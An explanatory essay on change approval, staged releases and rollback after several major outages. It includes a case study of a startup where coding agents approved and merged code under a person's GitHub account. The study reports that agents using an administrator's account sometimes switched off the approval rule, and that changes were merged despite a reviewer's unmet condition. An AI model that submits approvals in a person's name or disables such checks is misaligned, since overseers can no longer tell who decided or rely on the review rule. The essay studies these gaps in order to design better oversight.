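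For example, a gap in the finance team's file wouldn't trigger an automatic rollback. These safeguards can also fail. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) reports that a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag in May 2025. Customers then had trouble with virtual machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

A staged release also requires someone to choose which users get a change first. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many other companies' websites, runs separate copies of one of its services for different groups of customers and updates the copy for free customers first. This probably reduces the total harm, but it exposes free customers to new faults first. A person should be responsible for that choice because it imposes losses on some people to protect others.

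### Staged code, unstaged data

Of the four companies whose outages are described below, Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause, and CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare don't discuss whether AI wrote any of the code involved. The outages are still useful here because they test staging and rollback, which work the same way whoever wrote the change.

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the July update contained new detection rules for the existing program, and CrowdStrike didn't stage those. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists staged release of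 such rules as a step to prevent a recurrence.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a February version of the program, which defined a type of rule with 21 inputs but supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because their rules accepted anything in the 21st position, as did the first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

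In February, someone comparing the definition with the code could have noticed that the definition had 21 inputs and the code had 20. An approver in July would have been much less likely to notice the mismatch, because the new rule had passed an automated validator and four earlier rules of the same type had worked. A canary release would probably have revealed the fault quickly, since machines crashed soon after they loaded the rule. If the first stage had contained 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

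CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that hadn't received it, but it didn't fix those that had crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that just over 97% of its Windows installations were back online five days later, and about 99% after 10 days. So a fast rollback doesn't always mean the harm ends quickly.

Before its cloud outage in June 2025, Google had released the faulty code in stages. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in full on a customer's status page (Ventrata, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025), Google added a check on 29 May to the program that decides whether to accept requests to its cloud services, and released it region by region. The new code would run only when a certain kind of policy data arrived. None arrived during the rollout, so every region appeared healthy without having run the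 code. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields reached all regions within seconds, and the program crashed in each of them.

A reviewer in May could have seen in the diff that the code didn't handle missing values and had no feature flag. An approver could also have asked which tests ran the new code. The June update may have had no approver, since Google's first short report (Google, 2025) attributes the outage to an "invalid automated quota update". Google says a flag would have led it to catch the fault in staging. That seems right only if staging included a policy with blank fields, because a flag controls who runs the code but not what data the code receives.

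Google was well prepared to reverse the change because the May code came with an emergency off switch. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned the code off everywhere within 40. But in one large region, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded its database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's public status page and some customers' own monitoring, so people who needed to respond couldn't see what was wrong.

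In November 2025, a gradual release made an outage at Cloudflare harder to diagnose. The company was changing permissions on a database a few machines at a time (Cloudflare, 2025). On the updated machines, a query that built a file for detecting bots began to return duplicate entries. The file grew too large for the software that routes traffic, and the software failed. Cloudflare built a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. Some files came from updated machines and others didn't, so the network kept failing and recovering. This led engineers to suspect an attack at first. Most traffic recovered after about three hours.

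To prevent this, whoever approved the permission change would have had to know that a query elsewhere relied on seeing only one of two databases. The finance export's dependence on the column was similarly hidden, but Cloudflare's query was in the company's own code, where a person or an agent could have found it.

Cloudflare has since begun to release most internal configuration changes in stages, and its software keeps using the last working file if it can't read a new one. The company also says its new coding rules, which AI reviewers check, would have blocked the code that crashed. One rule bans the command that caused the crash. But rules written after an outage will naturally block its cause, so this is little evidence that they would prevent the next one.

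All three companies staged one part of a change while another part reached everyone almost at once. An owner who plans to rely on staging should therefore ask how the program, rules, policies and data files each reach users.

### A fault that lay dormant for three months

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 is harder to blame on incomplete staging. Its email service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The fault came from a fix to the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its office software. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft released the fix gradually over several weeks from July, and the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

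Under heavy load, the fix made tasks on a server wait for the same resource until the server stopped responding. Three conditions triggered this: nearly 14% of capacity was offline, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the servers that also handled email, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft (2026) considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the fault. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

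A rollout of several weeks is a weak test for a fault that appears only under a combination of conditions that occurs every few months. If the combination has a 1% chance of occurring each day, a three-week rollout has only a 19% chance of including it. Even if the combination does occur, a canary that receives little traffic might not reveal the fault.

Rolling back recent updates didn't work either, because the faulty one was months old, as Day reported in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage*. Engineers needed about 15 hours of troubleshooting before they could start to deploy a fix. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes five steps for each server, including two restarts. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that waiting traffic swamped servers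 as soon as they came back. It also reports that the isolation between groups of servers failed because of a separate problem, which Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna didn't describe.

An approver in July couldn't have predicted the events of November. They could have learned that Microsoft's load tests concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, which would have seemed cautious because weak machines usually fail first. But this fault was worse on newer machines with more cores. An engineer who specialised in this kind of queueing might have asked for a test on those, but most approvers would have had no reason to. With most of its remedies, Microsoft accepts that some faults will get through. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company will divide its servers into smaller groups that fail separately.

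### Harm that remains after a rollback

Microsoft found that no business messages were permanently lost. But some British hospitals cancelled operations and urgent cancer referrals were disrupted, and restoring the servers couldn't undo the delays to those patients' care.

When a change deletes data, undoing the code only stops further deletions. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new clean-up job that was supposed to remove blocks of customers' internet addresses that were marked for deletion. The job left a value blank in its request, and the program that handled the request returned every block instead of only the marked ones. The job then began to delete them all, working through the list gradually. When an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline.

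Restoring them took over four more hours. About 800 came back within the first two hours, but engineers had to restore roughly 300 by hand because the job had deleted their settings too. The code had passed a review that concentrated on the steps a customer would take rather than on a job that ran by itself. A reviewer could have found the fault by reading the request alongside the code that answered it. The job was a safety measure, part of Cloudflare's effort to replace risky manual work with automation.

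Cloudflare now plans to halt changes that happen too fast or too broadly. The job removed an average of 22 blocks a minute, so a limit of 50 removals would have stopped it in under three minutes. Such a limit works without anyone knowing whether a particular deletion is correct, and a person would have to decide only when a team intended to delete more than 50 blocks.

Messages, payments and secrets are also hard to take back:

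- A company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't make people unread the first one. Staging still helps, because a mistake at 1% exposure reaches 10,000 of a million customers.

- A shop can refund a double charge. It can't easily undo what happened in the meantime, such as a rent payment that failed because the customer's account was empty.

- A team can replace a leaked password, but it can't retrieve customers' medical records once somebody has copied them. Staging may not help at all, because one person who receives the password to the main database can copy everyone's records.

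Teams can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. They can hold outgoing email for 10 minutes, let someone cancel a batch of payments before it goes out, or hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. The delay has to last long enough for the harm to appear, and it can't help with a secret that has already leaked.

### What earlier research found about approval boards

Before agents wrote much code, arguments about approval were usually about change advisory boards, committees that approve other teams' changes before deployment. DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google, has surveyed software teams about these boards. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that teams that needed approval from a board or an outside manager deployed less often and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed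 about as often as other teams' changes. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures.

These are correlations in what people said about their own teams, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. The findings also concern approval by outsiders who may know little about the system, so they are weak evidence against asking the engineer who runs the finance export to approve the deletion. That engineer is outside the first team but knows what the deletion would break. DORA favours review by colleagues during development, supported by automated tests.

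DORA's 2024 report associated greater use of AI with less stable software delivery. Its 2025 report found the same, although by then AI use was also associated with faster delivery. If AI-assisted changes do fail more often, both review and staging become more valuable. But neither report shows that bringing back approval boards would reduce the failures.

### Which changes need a decision first?

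Staged release can replace prior approval if the stages limit whom a change can harm, any harm shows up before the next stage, and undoing the change repairs the harm to the people affected. A new button color meets all three conditions, as do most new features behind a flag that the team has tested. These changes need only someone ready to reverse them.

The column deletion meets none of the conditions. Every team shares one database, the harm appears at month-end, and the old code can't restore the values. A person should decide in advance on changes like this, as well as on mass emails, new ways of moving money, and wider access to secrets or personal data. They don't have to approve every email or payment, since they can approve a limit and let software work within it. A person should also decide in advance on any change that would reach all users at once, unless the team can stage it.

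Microsoft's July fix would have seemed to meet all three conditions, and an approver would probably have let it through too. Smaller groups of servers and rehearsed recovery protect a company from faults like that one better than another approval does.

Reversing a change takes preparation. Cloudflare ran its emergency tools on its own network, so an outage could lock out the engineers who had to fix it, and only a handful of people could use the backup route. It has since set up backup access for 18 important services and held a drill in April 2026 with more than 200 people. Someone also has to stay ready to reverse the change for as long as the harm might take to appear. An engineer who watches a deployment for 15 minutes will catch a crash but not a faulty month-end file. If the fault appears three weeks later, whoever is on call needs a record of what the change did and a tested way to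 undo it, because by then other changes may depend on it and the old version may no longer be safe to restore.

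## How can anyone tell that a person made the decision?

Approval records normally identify an account, so they may not show whether a person made the decision. If an agent works through a developer's GitHub login, the approval it submits looks exactly like one the developer gave by hand. A company that requires a person's approval for every deletion of stored data may therefore have an approval on record for each deletion, even if an agent submitted some of them.

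An approved change involves five steps: preparing it, reviewing it, deciding to accept it, submitting the approval and merging the code. In the invented case, one agent might prepare the column deletion and another might review it. An engineer might then read the second agent's findings, decide to accept the change and tell an agent to submit the approval, after which a script might merge the code. If the engineer had gone home without deciding and the agent had submitted the approval anyway, GitHub's record would be the same.

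Knowing whether a person made the decision matters for separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Companies use the rule so that one careless or dishonest person can't act alone. They usually check it by comparing account names, which works only if each account stands for one person.

### Approvals at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for analysts. The engineering team is Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and they opened pull requests, submitted approvals and merged code, mostly through his GitHub account. None of the agents had its own account.

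The study covers the 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associated 657 of them (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. He inferred that agents were involved in the other 428 because they came from his own account. The company merged 342 of those 428 during the period for which saved transcripts were available, and the transcripts show an agent opening 330 of the 342.

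From 3 October, GitHub enforced a rule that every change to the main branch needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of the required tests. Manji checked this independently using GitHub's records. His program accepted a merge only if the approval and the test result both came before it and applied to the exact version merged. Leaving aside a bot that updates dependencies, all 263 of the company's merges into the main branch in this period passed.

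He then searched the transcripts for approval commands that agents had issued and matched them to GitHub's records. For 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through his account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker from an agent on the engineer's side. In those 57 cases, agents had helped write the code and had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one person proposing the change and another approving it.

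Someone may still have decided on some of those 71 changes. Manji sometimes made the decision himself and had an agent pass it on, and sometimes left it to the agents, but he kept no record of which. For a change approved through his account, the evidence establishes the following:

| Step | What the records and transcripts establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | That an agent took part, if it left a marker or a transcript | How much of the code it wrote |
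| Reviewing | That an agent reviewed the change | What a person read, if anything |
| Deciding | Nothing | Whether the technical lead or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | The account, and the agent session that used it | Nothing |
| Merging | The account, and usually the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts. Agents may have had a part in those too, but Manji couldn't check because he had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer told him that agents draft the reviews, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. Before 3 October, enforcement also lapsed at times because agents using an administrator's account could switch the rule off.

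The study covers one small company, where the strict rule had been in force for only two weeks. Manji ran the process he was studying, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help with the analysis and the writing. The 27% figure is therefore weak evidence about other companies. But one case is enough to show that a company can have a valid approval for every change and still be unable to tell who made the decision.

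### What the two engineers added

Both engineers told Manji that their reviews had made a difference when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One found that a new test passed in the automated checks but failed three times out of five on the engineer's own machine, and the team fixed it before merging. The other mentioned boundary values, the inputs at the edge of what a program should accept, and thought review added little when it meant reading the diff "on its own, like a model would". Neither fully agreed that they had read and understood every changed line. They rated that statement 3 and 4 out of 5.

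These are two people answering their own manager, so their answers are weak evidence.

The records also left out part of a decision that a person had clearly made. One of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account with the condition unmet. The engineer hadn't agreed to merge either change without the fix, and later opened a separate pull request to add it for one of them.

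Manji concludes that reviewers should put conditions in a request for changes, because the platform counts an approval in full even when the reviewer's comment includes a condition. For example, if the finance engineer approved the column deletion with the comment "fine, once we've closed the month", a script could delete the column a minute later.

### Who merges and who decides

Public projects have the same gap in their records. Chung and Hassan (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools, mostly from mid-2025, and recorded who started each one and which account merged it (*Collaborator or Assistant?*). With Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests. But across all five tools, automated accounts did only 54 of the merges (0.24%). In 33 of the 54, a person had reviewed the change first, so the bot had probably carried out that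 person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, though somebody may have told GitHub in advance to merge them once the tests passed.

Chung and Hassan treat those 21 as an upper limit on the number of merges that agents decided for themselves, which holds only if agents don't use people's accounts. Their method counts an account as human unless GitHub lists it as a bot or its name contains a word such as "bot" or "copilot", so it would have classed nearly all of Bashi AI's merges as human. The same problem may affect their finding that people started over 95% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, because an agent that commits code under its user's name appears as that user. Chung and Hassan also point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review leave identical entries in the log.

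Even when a person reviews the change, the reviewer is often the person who has been working with the agent. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, which found that usually one developer read the change and the rest of the project never saw it. LeadDev, apparently covering the same study, reports that the same developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work in 79% of the pull requests, and that only one workflow in eight involved more than one person.

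If a person asks an agent with its own account to make a change and then approves it, the change appears to have an author and a separate approver, although only one person took part. According to Manji, GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval toward the required reviews when its own coding agent did the work.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that Copilot's review agent can submit an approval that counts toward the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. GitHub cancels the approval if anyone adds new commits. Every Copilot review now also includes an opinion on whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that opinion doesn't count as an approval.

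An approval under Copilot's own name is a more accurate record than an agent's approval under a person's name. But letting Copilot approve changes can alter what an existing rule means. A company that requires one approval may have told its customers that a second person checks every change, and that would no longer be true.

### What auditors ask

Bashi AI wanted reliable records because it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria for these audits. Criterion CC8.1 in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) calls for a company to authorize, document, test, approve and implement changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures", which covers the column deletion as well as ordinary code. The accompanying guidance, revised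 in 2022, puts authorization before development, and testing and approval before implementation. It also calls for a process for emergency changes. CC8.1 does not require the approver to be a person, or two people to be involved.

Manji expects an auditor to ask these questions about a change:

- Who approved it?
- Was the version they approved the one that the company merged?
- Did the required tests pass first?
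- Did anything bypass the process?
- Who merged it?

He thinks an auditor would look at changes that had reached production and would read the approvals as his own. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. He plans to disclose that agents submitted the approvals. No auditor has yet examined the evidence.

Vercel and Intercom both let agents approve some changes, and both say this is compatible with SOC 2. Vercel argues that frameworks like SOC 2 require a well-defined process for managing changes, rather than manual review by a colleague. It also claims that its agent leaves better evidence, because 52% of approvals had no documentation when people had to approve everything, whereas every pull request now has a written risk assessment. Intercom labels and logs every agent approval, and says the evidence is the same whether a person or an agent approves. It says it went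 to its auditors, Schellman, before expanding the system, to confirm that its process met SOC 2 and several other standards.

The two companies seem to read CC8.1 correctly, but other parts of the criteria fit their position less well. Under the guidance, companies should separate incompatible duties, or find alternative controls where that isn't practical, and "competent personnel with sufficient authority" should carry out controls. A company could reply that its people set the agent's rules and monitor the results. An auditor might accept that, but neither company's post quotes an auditor.

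The larger difference from Bashi AI is that Vercel and Intercom record the agent as the approver. SOC 2 largely lets a company choose its own controls, but the auditor then tests whether they work as the company described. Bashi AI had chosen approval by someone other than the author as its evidence. Under the guidance, a company should also identify and authenticate both people and software before they can access protected information, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that logs in as a person.

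### A standard that requires two people

SLSA, a security framework meant to stop people tampering with software before it reaches users, is stricter. SLSA (2025) described a draft that added two-party review as Level 4, and SLSA's *Source* now lists this as the highest of its four levels for source code. Two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in, and the definition of a trusted person begins with "a human". One can propose the change and the other review it, or both can review it. If an agent proposes a change under its own account, two people therefore have to review it, and another agent's approval doesn't count as one of the two.

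The requirement applies to the final version of the change, and an approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. An organization may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, provided no single person can alter its identity or code. A general coding agent probably shouldn't qualify, because any engineer could ask it for a malicious change, even if no engineer could edit its code alone.

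Going by the account records, all 263 of Bashi AI's merges would appear to comply with this rule, but the company couldn't show that two people had agreed to each one. The doubt applies not only to the 71 but also to another 185 merges, which were pull requests that Manji's agents had opened and an engineer's account had approved. If Manji hadn't looked at one of those changes, at most one person, the engineer, had.

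SLSA also has a narrower purpose than approval in general. It aims to make it harder for one person to slip something harmful into the code. Two programmers on the first team could satisfy the rule and still delete the column that finance needs.

### What to record

To show that a person decided, a company should first give its agents their own accounts, then have people approve from a login that no agent can use. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because permission to open a pull request includes permission to review one. Manji therefore suggests requiring approval from a code owner (someone listed as responsible for particular files) and naming only people as code owners. Agents could still comment, review and merge, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule, and only people could change the rule. He hadn't yet tested this when he wrote the paper.

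Pressing the approval button by hand shouldn't take much time. In the last 15 working days of the study, Manji's account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests, or about six a day. Pressing the button six times takes a minute, and any time beyond that is spent deciding what to approve.

The record should also name the owner. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsing a particular change from being accountable for the code afterwards, and a team can be accountable for a change that nobody endorsed. If one person is named as owner and approves the change from their own login, the same person endorses the change and is accountable for the code. An agent's note that the owner has agreed is weak evidence, because the agent could write it whether or not the owner had agreed.

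GitHub already stores the exact version that each approval applies to, and can cancel the approval when the code changes. At Bashi AI, a quarter of pull requests had an approval cancelled this way between 28 September and 16 October. Of the 106 cancelled approvals, 29 were cancelled only because someone had brought the branch up to date with the main branch. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". With strict version matching, people may therefore get used to approving without looking, unless a tool shows them what has changed since they last approved.

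An approval can also go out of date while the code stays the same, so approvals that depend on timing need an expiry date. If the owner approves the column deletion on the 5th because month-end is far off, and a script merges it on the 30th, the code still matches the approved version, but the reason for approving it no longer applies.

Finally, the record should state what the approval asserts. "Approved" might mean that the person read every line, checked an agent's findings or accepted the risk of a loss. At Bashi AI, by one engineer's account, it means that the person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. For the column, after finance has completed one month-end without it, the record might look like this:

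| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change and version | Delete the column; the identifier of the exact commit |
| Prepared by | The first team's agent, under its own account |
| Reviewed by | A second agent, and the engineer who runs the finance export |
| Owner | The manager responsible for both teams, from a login no agent holds |
| What the owner asserts | The last month-end ran without the column, the team has restored the archived values in a test, and the remaining risk is acceptable |
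| Not checked | Whether the annual audit reads the column |
| Outstanding conditions | None |
| Expires | The day before the next month-end |

The manager could still fill this in without thinking, or give an agent the password, but the entries are specific enough for someone to prove them wrong. An auditor can look for the log of the test restoration and ask the manager what it showed.
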